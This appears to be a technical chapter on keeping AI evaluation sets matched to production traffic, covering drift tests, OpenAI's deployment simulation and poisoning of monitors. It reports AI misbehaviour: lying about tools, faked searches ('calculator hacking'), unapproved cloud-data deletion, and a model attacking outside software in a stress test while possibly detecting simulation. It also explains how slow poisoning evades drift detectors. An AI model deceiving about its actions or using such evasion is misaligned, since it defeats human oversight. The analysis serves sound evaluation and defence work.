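| Write synthetic requests | Works when nobody may copy users' words | Matches production only in the features given to the generator |
| Replace the whole set on a schedule | Removes outdated answers too | Breaks the comparison with earlier scores |

To match production without discarding anything, the company has to add 75 drafting tasks and 175 spreadsheet tasks to the office assistant's 1,000 items. It should draw these at random from production requests of each type. Using requests that drew complaints, which are already on file, would make the assistant look worse than it is. If the added spreadsheet tasks all came from complaints and the assistant succeeded on only 10% of them, its measured success rate for spreadsheet work would fall from 60% to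 37%. The overall score would fall to 71%, although the success rate for users would still be 78%.

Even a random sample of new tasks doesn't correct the estimate enough if out-of-date tasks stay in the set. Suppose again that 80% of spreadsheet requests are now for financial models, so the true success rate for spreadsheet work is 45%. The 200 old tasks and 175 new ones together give an estimate of 53%. The new tasks alone give about 45%, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the company should retire the old tasks or give them less weight.

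How often to replace items depends on how fast the traffic changes. Each percentage point of traffic that shifts from short questions to spreadsheet work lowers the assistant's success rate by 0.3 points. If one point shifts every week, the evaluation score will be off by 2 points in just under seven weeks, so a company that tolerates a 2-point error needs new items about every six weeks. Replacing items on a fixed schedule also limits how long an outdated answer can go unnoticed.

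### A frozen core beside a refreshed part

Suppose that model A scores 78% on the March evaluation set, and its successor, model B, scores 76% on a new set drawn in June. The company can't tell from these figures whether the model got worse or the requests got harder. If it also runs model A on the June set and gets 73%, it can separate the two:

76 − 78 = (76 − 73) + (73 − 78) = 3 − 5

Model B is 3 points better than model A on June's requests, which are 5 points harder for model A than March's were.

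This comparison requires model A to still be available. A *frozen core* avoids that requirement. It is a group of items that stays the same from one version of the evaluation set to the next, so every model has a score on it, including retired ones. The company might freeze 300 of its 1,000 items and redraw the other 700 every quarter. The core measures how models differ on fixed requests, and the refreshed part estimates how well the current model serves current users. The company should report the two scores separately, since their average would measure neither of these things.

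A small core can't detect small improvements. If two models get different results on 10% of the 300 items, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so a 3-point improvement could be chance. With 1,000 items the margin is about 2 points.

Cores also become less useful over time, because their answers go out of date, their items may leak into training data, and models eventually get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, drops two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them. A company that retires a core should first run at least one model on both the old core and the new one, to link the two series of scores.

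Scores on frozen items can still change if the grading changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that 97.9% of GPT-5.5's replies to a set of difficult prompts about violent crime were safe. In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 94.0% on the benchmark of the same name and the new GPT-5.6 Sol 93.4%. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's score with GPT-5.5's April score suggests a fall of 4.5 points, but the two July scores differ by only 0.6. OpenAI warns that policies, graders, datasets and even the versions of older models change between cards. To isolate the effect of the grader, a company can store a model's replies to the core and regrade them whenever the grader changes.

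### How OpenAI simulates a deployment

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. It calls the method *deployment simulation*, and Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** They draw user messages uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the *prefix*) and remove everything after it.
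2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to production as they can make it.
3. **Audit.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Estimate.** They add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading prompt for each category, and have a language model grade the replies. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
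5. **Check.** After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies. They compare the forecast with the actual rate and look for kinds of misbehaviour that the audit missed.

The method simulates one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model over many turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

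Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, the API, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining traffic. The office assistant's engineers could hardly exclude conversations with attached files, because many spreadsheet requests include one.

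### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as false claims about using a tool. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. One baseline was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", a test that covers nine types of disallowed content and was built from production requests that had led earlier models to misbehave.

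Over the three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of a type covered by both methods changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. The gap narrows when small changes are included, with deployment simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

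The sizes of the forecasts were also informative. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, which means that a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. Some errors were far larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
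|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in the rate of this behavior, but the rate tripled, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

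The table also shows why deployment simulation did no better overall than the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the observed counts would be if that forecast were right. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It correctly predicted the jump in lying about tools, but its errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain.

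The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The first result is limited evidence for the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected for large changes, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. A safety team may still prefer a method that warns of some large increases, even if it is less accurate when rates change little.

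Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. In the corrected analysis, the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts has a p-value of 0.047, and they say this isn't a confirmatory result.

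The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real success. Williams and colleagues showed afterwards that it would have revealed calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, before the model's release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 production conversations found nothing new. In a sample of that size, a behaviour with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than 10 times with a probability of only 0.5%. A new behaviour above that rate is therefore unlikely if the audit always detects one that occurs at least 10 times, but a single known case can't confirm that assumption.

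### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users now send different prompts, or because the replay differs from real use in some other way. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. They could then make three comparisons:

- **Environment error:** GPT-5.4 replayed on its own prefixes, against GPT-5.4 in production. The model and the prompts are the same, so any gap beyond sampling noise comes from the replay.
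- **Prompt error:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against GPT-5.4 replayed on its own. Only the prompts differ.
- **Full error:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's prefixes, against GPT-5.4 in production.

As ratios, the parts multiply:

forecast / actual = (replay on old prompts / replay on new prompts) × (replay on new prompts / actual)

The two errors can also partly cancel. If the replay halves the rate of some misbehaviour but the old prompts provoke it 1.5 times as often, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the actual rate, which is a smaller error than either would cause alone.

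The biggest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from production, a mismatch they have since corrected. In the July card, OpenAI reports a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. Some of the errors for deception and similar behaviour are still too large to be sampling noise.

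So a fingerprint could show a perfect match between the replayed prompts and production while the forecasts were badly wrong. De-identification is one possible cause. In the April card, OpenAI says removing personal details from conversations may have led the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none. Any company that replays traffic should therefore run the replay on its current model first, since it already knows the rates the replay should reproduce.

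The small prompt error is also specific to these releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of one product, released about three months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that a new tool or a big jump in what a model can do could change the prompts much more.

Comparing two models within the same replay avoids some of these problems, because errors that affect both models equally cancel out. OpenAI now does this for coding agents. To test GPT-6 Astra, it had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks from the same points, with a language model supplying the tool results. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

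The replay was not perfectly realistic. A judge mistook it for the original session 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from several models. This awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, since Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model showed it. For an earlier release, replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more serious unapproved actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model.

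### Which weeks to sample

A company that replays conversations must also decide how far back to go. Williams and colleagues compared how much the weekly rate of misbehaviour varied within each deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. At the median, the variation within a deployment was larger, although the largest changes occurred between models. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) during deployments, so users' behaviour may not have been the only cause of the variation within them.

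This variation made Williams and colleagues doubt their long windows, which they had chosen for broader coverage. GPT-5.2's prefixes came from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the winter holidays, and the check on GPT-5.4 began on 12 March. A sample from late February would probably have been closer to what GPT-5.4's users asked, but it would have contained fewer seasonal requests. One solution is to estimate current rates from the last few whole weeks and keep an older sample for requests that return every year, such as tax questions.

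If rates can change this much under one model, the evaluation set needs refreshing between model releases as well as when a new model comes out. The check after release also needs repeating. For GPT-5.4, it covered days 7 to 21 after release, and a forecast that was accurate for those two weeks could be wrong a month later.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. They drew 100,000 of its conversations at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 regenerate the last reply in each, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given category 63.9% of the time, compared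 with 50% for guessing.

This is a good result for conversations that were two to three years old, but it supports only rough estimates. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An outside auditor could use such estimates to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to confirm that a rate had doubled.

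WildChat prompts did reproduce one model-specific failure. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on them about as often as it did in production, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in the original conversations, did not do this. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new model's failures, as long as they create situations in which those failures can occur.

The estimates were much worse for misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such categories as for the rest. That figure probably depends on a few extreme ratios, because the average error they report across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, is only 3.6. But a second measure, which allows for sampling noise in rare events, also showed significantly larger errors for the six. The errors are probably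 larger because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

OpenAI's graders use a model's private reasoning to detect deception, but outside auditors usually can't see that reasoning either. Without it, the average WildChat error for these categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was concentrated in some categories, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

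### Rare and severe failures

The more closely an evaluation set matches production, the fewer rare cases it contains. OpenAI says its simulations are limited to events that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. By the 3/p rule, a sample needs about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance of including one event of that frequency, and a severe failure can matter even if it is much rarer.

Williams and colleagues propose *oversampling*, a stratified sample that favours risky cases. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations as risky. Severe failures occur in 1 in 1,000 of those and in 1 in a million of the others, or about 1.1 in 100,000 overall. The company can replay only 20,000 conversations. A uniform sample of that size would contain 0.2 failures on average, so it would probably contain none. If the company instead replays 10,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged conversations, it can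 expect about ten failures, nearly all of them in the flagged half.

Ten failures in 20,000 would be a rate of 50 in 100,000, which is far too high. To correct it, the company multiplies the failure rate in each group by that group's share of traffic:

0.01 × 10/10,000 + 0.99 × 0/10,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This is close to the true rate, and the company also has ten failures to study. But a single failure among the unflagged conversations would raise the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. Even if none turned up, the true rate among unflagged conversations could be as high as 3 in 10,000. Oversampling therefore measures the risks that the classifier recognises but gives little protection against others.

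*Stress tests* use situations chosen because the system is likely to fail in them. They can cover cases that no sampled conversation contains, such as a tool that users don't have yet. Their failure rates don't measure how common the failures are in production. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the challenging prompts on harassment, more than 300 times the 0.063% rate in production. If a company added such prompts to its representative set, the overall score would no longer reflect production traffic, so it should keep the two sets apart and report both results.

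A stress test in the GPT-6 Astra card found behavior that replay can miss. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 54,218 replayed coding tasks came from ordinary engineering work, so a low rate of serious flags there is weak evidence of how Astra would behave in a situation like this. The stress test is also limited, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and may have attacked only when it thought so.

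Ordinary conversations might reveal more about severe risks than this implies. Sheahan and Carroll had models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked a judge to look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Anthropic's audit tool Petri, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also governs severe failures, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults, such as complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Even if the first is, a ranking shows only which model is safer, not how often it fails or in what way, so a company would still need the stress tests.

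## When an attacker shapes the traffic or the baseline

The tests described so far assume that nobody sends requests to influence the result. But anyone who can use a public AI product contributes to its traffic, and some people have a reason to distort it. An outsider can open accounts, choose what to send and how often, and rate the answers, but unlike a developer who selects the sample, they normally can't edit the company's logs or stored fingerprints.

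An attacker may want to cause false alarms. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, note that an attacker can send so much nonsense that the operators tire of the alarms and turn the detector off. An attacker may also want to hide a real change, such as a new kind of misuse, until it looks normal.

A third aim is to distort an evaluation set that the company will draw from its traffic. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied public leaderboards where visitors write prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. Visitors can raise a model's rank through their choice of prompts, even if every vote is honest. If developers later reuse the prompts as an evaluation set, that set will favour similar models too. Attackers can also use ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few hundred pieces of user feedback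 can measurably change a model that learns from them, and that the change affects other users.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that hostile drift, unlike ordinary drift, depends on the deployed system, because the attacker first studies the system and then looks for changes that harm it without setting off an alarm. The attacker also chooses when the change happens, so a defence that waits for measurable drift always responds late, as *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) observes about attacks on computer networks.

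### How far a share of the traffic can move a fingerprint

Let q be the distribution of ordinary requests, g the distribution of the attacker's requests, and ε the attacker's share of all traffic. The company then observes the mixture

q′ = (1 − ε)q + εg

Subtracting q gives q′ − q = ε(g − q), so the total variation distance between q′ and q is ε times the distance between g and q, which can't exceed 1. **An attacker who controls a share ε of the traffic can therefore move the total variation distance by at most ε**, and can reach this limit only by sending kinds of requests that nobody else sends.

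Suppose an attacker controls 5% of the office assistant's traffic and sends only spreadsheet requests. The share of spreadsheet requests rises from 30% to 0.95 × 30 + 5 = 33.5%, which is a distance of 0.035. The reweighted score falls from 78% to 0.95 × 78 + 0.05 × 60 = 77.1%. If the company tolerates an error of 2 points, this attacker can't do much harm to the estimate.

The bound also limits how much real drift an attacker can hide. The true distance between the evaluation set and production is 0.10, so an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can't lower the measured distance below 0.05. With these three categories, the lowest value the attacker can reach is 0.085, because they can dilute the extra spreadsheet work but not remove it.

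However, the bound applies only to total variation distance. The Jensen–Shannon distance and the population stability index react much more strongly to a small new category. The bound also doesn't prevent false alarms. With 10,000 records on each side, the chi-squared test would almost certainly detect the rise from 30% to 33.5%, even though that rise changes the score by less than a point. A test with a tolerance is therefore harder to trigger deliberately than a test of exact equality.

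An attacker's influence depends on their share of requests, not of accounts. On Chutes, where ten accounts sent more than three quarters of the traffic in an hour, a single large customer could have an ε of 20% or more. A large service is harder to influence only because the same share takes more requests. Fleisig and colleagues found the same on leaderboards, where the number of manipulated entries needed to move a model grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

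### Changes that a fingerprint can't register

Many different distributions share the same fingerprint, and no test on the fingerprint can tell them apart. ProxyDrift's scores, for example, miss changes in how labels combine. In the extreme case, two samples can match on every separate label and still have no type of request in common:

| Type of request | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| English, law | 50% | 0% |
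| English, medicine | 0% | 50% |
| Japanese, law | 0% | 50% |
| Japanese, medicine | 50% | 0% |

Both samples are half English and half about law. A fingerprint that records language and subject separately gives a distance of 0, but the distance between the full distributions is 1. A table of label pairs would show this difference but miss some changes that appear only in combinations of three labels.

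Tests on embeddings have a similar limit, since they cannot detect a change in text that the embedding model cuts off. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that many commonly used drift detectors fail to detect certain kinds of substantial drift. Rabanser and colleagues' guess that hidden shifts are very rare does not apply to attacks, because it excluded deliberate shifts.

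### Slow change and references that learn from traffic

If a monitor updates its reference from recent traffic, the records it accepts now affect which records it accepts later. Security researchers call deliberate interference with this process *poisoning*. They studied it long before chatbots, in systems that flag unusual network traffic. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluated poisoning against one such system and developed a defence.

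Kloft and Laskov worked out how much poisoning it takes for a very simple detector. It stores the average of the records seen so far and flags any new record that lies farther from the average than a fixed radius. Each record it accepts shifts the average slightly. If the reference starts with n records and keeps all of them, i hostile records can shift the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If the reference keeps a constant size by dropping old records, the shift can reach i/n. With 1,000 records at the start, an attacker would need at least this many:

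| Shift of the average | Reference that keeps growing | Reference of constant size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,000 | 5,000 |

A growing reference is much harder to poison because each new record has less influence on it. But for the same reason, it adapts slowly to legitimate changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

The table assumes that the attacker supplies every new record. Kloft and Laskov also consider an attacker who supplies only a share ν of them, while the rest stay centred on the original average. Suppose the average has settled at a distance D from where it began, measured in radii. The detector accepts hostile records up to one radius beyond that, at D + 1, so the new average of all records is ν(D + 1). Setting this equal to D gives

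D = ν/(1 − ν)

With 5% of the records, the attacker can shift the average by at most about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. With 20%, the limit is 0.25 radii, and a shift of one radius would take half of the traffic. Limiting the attacker's share therefore protects even a reference that keeps updating. In practice, ordinary traffic also moves, and the company can't easily tell that movement from the attacker's.

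Poisoning works better on some detectors than on others. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported that autoencoders, a type of neural network, were robust to it when they monitored industrial control systems and kept learning from new data.

Recent work has found the same weakness in other kinds of monitors. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. It compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with earlier predictions it accepted. An idealised attacker who moved the prediction in steps small enough to be accepted caused false alarms in 64% of the periods when the machine was healthy. *ConfGuard* proposes comparing new predictions with the last state that a person verified instead. The range allowed around a fixed reference also has to be reasonably narrow. A simpler check that accepted anything within a wide fixed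 range allowed false alarms in all of the healthy periods.

The length of the comparison window also matters. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) shows that a detector that checks only a short window of a surgical robot's movement can't detect a sufficiently slow change, no matter how far the robot's arm eventually strays. The proposed system adds a second check over a longer period. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) corrupted simulated robots' sensor readings at different speeds and found that detectors almost always caught corruption above a certain speed and almost never caught it below. One type of robot was so unstable that at some corruption speeds it fell over before any detector raised an alarm.

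A system that learns from its traffic can hide drift from a monitor even without an attacker. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) monitored the error rate of a classifier that retrained itself continuously. At one alarm threshold, the monitor missed 8% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of changes that raised it by 50 points. The classifier adapted to the larger changes so quickly that the errors stopped before the monitor had counted enough of them to raise an alarm. The finding is about monitoring errors rather than inputs, but a company that monitors both should record when its model is retrained.

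### What it costs to freeze the reference

An attacker cannot shift a frozen reference, but benign drift then accumulates and hides smaller changes. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on quantum key distribution (a method of sharing encryption keys), therefore uses both a fixed and a moving reference. The moving reference cancels slow benign drift but can miss an attack that builds up over a longer period than the reference window. The fixed reference eventually detects such an attack, but with less statistical power.

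In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for 15 combinations of detector and dataset from industrial control systems. They scored each by AUC, here the probability that a moment during an attack looks more unusual than a normal one. The average AUC was 0.751 with a fixed reference and 0.759 with a regularly updated one, but the effect varied widely. Updating raised one AUC from 0.45 to 0.79 and lowered another from 0.89 to 0.52. Although updates paused during periods with many alarms, they sometimes still absorbed a long attack into the reference.

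Updating only where the old reference fitted the new data very badly raised the average to 0.809. This rule required each complete recording, so a live monitor couldn't have applied it in the same way, and it did not work reliably on a set of short factory processes. For the office assistant, it is safer to keep the reference frozen until a person has reviewed the change and approved the update. That takes staff time, and the alarm keeps sounding until someone approves a legitimate change.

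### Limiting what one account can contribute

A cap on the number of records per account turns the ε bound into a practical limit. If a sample has 10,000 records and no account supplies more than 20, someone with ten accounts can fill at most 200 places, or 2% of the sample. Reaching 5% would take 25 accounts. Because one person can open several accounts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring verified logins, so that manipulation needs many people to cooperate. Verified logins make the product less convenient and require the company to hold more personal data. As usual, the cap also makes large honest customers count for less than their real share.

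Fleisig and colleagues also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that an attacker gains little by flooding one group. This works only for groups the company has thought to define. Equal weighting also gives small groups a lot of influence. With 20 equally weighted groups, a group with 0.1% of the traffic determines 5% of the score, and an attacker could fill such a group with relatively few prompts. An evaluation set weighted this way no longer represents production, so it is better suited to a leaderboard than to estimating how well users are served.

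### Tests that allow for corrupted records

An ordinary two-sample test can fail when an attacker controls only a few records. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, drew two samples from the same distribution and replaced some of the records in one with extreme values. The usual MMD test then raised an alarm every time. Their alternative lets the user choose a number r of records that may be corrupted. It works with any statistic T that a single record can change only by a limited amount, Δ. The procedure shuffles the records as usual to find the threshold c that chance would exceed 5% of the time, and raises an alarm only if

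T > c + 2rΔ

The factor of 2 is there because r corrupted records can both raise the statistic by rΔ and lower the shuffled threshold by rΔ. If at most r records are corrupted and the others come from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any sample size and whatever the corrupted records contain.

For total variation distance with n records on each side, Δ is 1/n. For the office assistant, with 1,000 records on each side, c is about 0.05.

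| Corrupted records allowed | Alarm threshold | Typical result for the true drift of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | alarm |
| 10 (1%) | 0.07 | alarm |
| 50 (5%) | 0.15 | no alarm |

More data doesn't solve this if the attacker's share stays the same. With 100,000 records on each side, 5% would be 5,000 records, and the threshold would still be above 0.10. Below that threshold, the test can't distinguish ordinary drift from a change an attacker might have caused, so it flags neither.

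The company can reduce the loss if it has labelled its whole evaluation set and nobody outside the company can change that set. Then only the production side can vary, so r corrupted records can change the distance by at most r/n. With 1,000 production requests, 5% of them corrupted, the threshold falls to about 0.085, so the test would usually detect the drift of 0.10. If the attacker used that 5% to hide the drift, the test would detect it about half the time.

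For MMD, Schrab and Kim prove that the protection reduces the test's power only slightly while r is below roughly the square root of the sample size n, which is about 45 records out of 2,000 or 1,000 out of a million. Above that, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect grows in proportion to r/n, and no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In one experiment, their test tolerated 800 corrupted records out of 2,000 and could still detect larger amounts of corruption. But the replacement values lay extremely far from the original data, so this result is weak evidence about subtle changes in user requests. A rival method that adds random noise, as differential privacy does, had less power in all their experiments.

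The guarantee depends on choosing a high enough r in advance. A cap per account also helps, because the company can then set r to the cap times the number of accounts it thinks one attacker could hold.

### Different fingerprints, secret features and human review

Using several kinds of fingerprints leaves fewer changes undetected, because a change escapes only if every fingerprint misses it. The fingerprints need to measure different things, such as category counts, embeddings and request lengths. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested two drift detectors on programs altered to look harmless. One detector could rate a program as unusual while the other rated it as ordinary, because one measures distance from typical programs and the other measures distance from the classifier's decision boundary.

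Adding fingerprints also raises the chance of a false alarm unless the company uses stricter thresholds. With five fingerprints and a Bonferroni correction, it would test each at 1% instead of 5%. For the office assistant with 200 records on each side, the stricter threshold lowers the chi-squared test's power from 60% to about 36%.

The company could also keep some features secret, so that an attacker doesn't know what to imitate. Kloft and Laskov warn against relying on this. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, that a security system should remain safe even if the attacker knows how it works. They also assume that an attacker can collect similar data and reconstruct the model. Secrecy also prevents outside auditors from checking the fingerprint. A secret that the company can easily replace is more useful, such as a random choice of which requests to sample. If the company makes that choice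 after the requests have arrived, an attacker can't know which ones will count, even if the rest of the method is public.

People can examine what the fingerprints can't explain, for example by reading a few requests from every new cluster before those requests enter the reference. Their time is limited, and an attacker can waste it by creating many odd but harmless clusters. Yang and colleagues assumed in most of their experiments that analysts could inspect the 500 most unusual programs, out of about 6,200 in one dataset. Under that limit, an attack ranked 501st would escape inspection. Adding a few randomly chosen requests to the review queue gives ordinary-looking ones some chance of being read. Where privacy rules prevent staff from reading requests, as at Microsoft, reviewers may have only labels and summaries.

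Sethi and Kantardzic argue that designers should plan for attacks when building the classifier, not just when choosing the monitor. In their experiments, traditional detectors that used a few labels missed drift caused by attackers, while a system designed this way detected it with labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

### Attacks too rare to move a fingerprint

Many attacks require only a few requests, and one success could be serious. If 1 in 100,000 requests tries to steal another customer's files, these requests can change the total variation distance by at most 0.00001. A sample of a million requests would contain about ten of them, and no drift test will detect them, because chance alone typically changes the share of spreadsheet work in a sample that size by about 0.0005.

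Catching an attacker's requests takes a detector that examines each request as it arrives, together with its context. These requests are rare, so most of the detector's alarms will be false. Combining evidence from all of an account's requests can help, because an attacker often has to try several times.

Examining requests one at a time has the opposite weakness. A thousand spreadsheet requests from newly opened accounts may each be normal, and only their number is suspicious. A fingerprint can reveal the unusual number, so the two kinds of monitoring cover different attacks.

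Hostile requests belong in the reference sample because people who try to misuse the assistant are part of its real traffic, and the assistant has to respond to them properly. Suppose 2% of requests are hostile and the assistant handles half of them correctly, compared with 78% of the others. Its overall success rate is 77.4%. Deleting the hostile requests would raise the reported rate to 78% but remove the cases where the assistant does worst. It is better to keep them, label them, and report the results with and without them. The same applies to requests that someone seems to have sent only to distort the monitor, because the company will rarely be sure of the sender's purpose. If the two results differ by more than the tolerance, the company should examine the suspected requests more closely before changing the evaluation set.

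## When the sample is not from the source it claims

A drift test compares two sets of records, but it cannot check that a sample labelled "production, June" came from June's production traffic. It produces a p-value whether or not the label is correct. Wrong labels are usually honest mistakes, but a developer may also pick records to impress an outside evaluator.

### Honest mistakes

An automated evaluation run often reaches the model through the same interface as a customer's program, so its requests can end up in the production log. So can requests from the company's own monitoring scripts and from staff trying out a feature, which is one reason to exclude employees, as Williams and colleagues did.

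Other samples contain only real requests but cover too narrow a range. If the company keeps European records in a separate store for legal reasons, a program that reads only the American store produces a one-region sample. Seegmiller and Preum's very low MAUVE scores between regions suggest that such a sample could be a poor substitute for the whole. A data transfer can also stop unnoticed, so that a sample labeled "June" contains requests to a version of the product that the company replaced in March.

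A drift test will usually miss a wrong source if both samples come from it. For example, if the monitor draws fresh records from the March store every month, each sample differs from the last only by chance, and the test raises only its usual few false alarms. Exact copies are easier to detect because they match more closely than independent samples would. With three categories and 1,000 records in each sample, two independent samples of unchanged traffic give a chi-squared value below 0.02 only about 1% of the time, so a run of values that low suggests that the samples share records.

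### How much drift a mixture hides

Suppose that a share π of the production sample is really evaluation traffic. With p for the evaluation shares and q for the true production shares, the sample's shares are

q′ = (1 − π)q + πp

This is the formula for hostile traffic, with evaluation requests in place of the attacker's. Subtracting p gives

q′ − p = (1 − π)(q − p)

Every visible difference shrinks by the factor 1 − π, and so does the total variation distance. The chi-squared statistic adds up squared differences, so it shrinks by about (1 − π)². It also grows in proportion to the number of records, so the test needs about 1/(1 − π)² times as many to keep the same power. For the office assistant, with 1,000 records a side in the middle columns:

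| π | Visible distance | Chi-squared | p-value | Records per side for 60% power | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 31.1 | 0.0000002 | 200 | 78.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 17.9 | 0.0001 | 350 | 78.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 8.2 | 0.017 | 760 | 79.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 2,900 | 80.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no number is enough | 81.0% |

At π = 0.5, the test would still raise an alarm, but the company would estimate that its success rate had fallen by 1.5 points instead of 3. With a tolerance of 2 points, it would do nothing. Collecting more records would restore the test's power but leave the estimate wrong. If the company knows π, it can divide the visible distance by 1 − π to get the true distance. If it knows only that π is at most 20%, a visible distance of 0.08 means a true distance between 0.08 and 0.10.

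Stray records can hide drift even when they don't come from the evaluation set. Suppose a script sends the same short question once a minute to check that the service is running, while customers send 10,000 requests a day. The script's 1,440 requests raise the share of short questions from 40% to 47.6%, close to the evaluation set's 50%, and the measured distance falls from 0.10 to 0.06. A script that sent spreadsheet requests would exaggerate the drift instead.

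### Checking where the records came from

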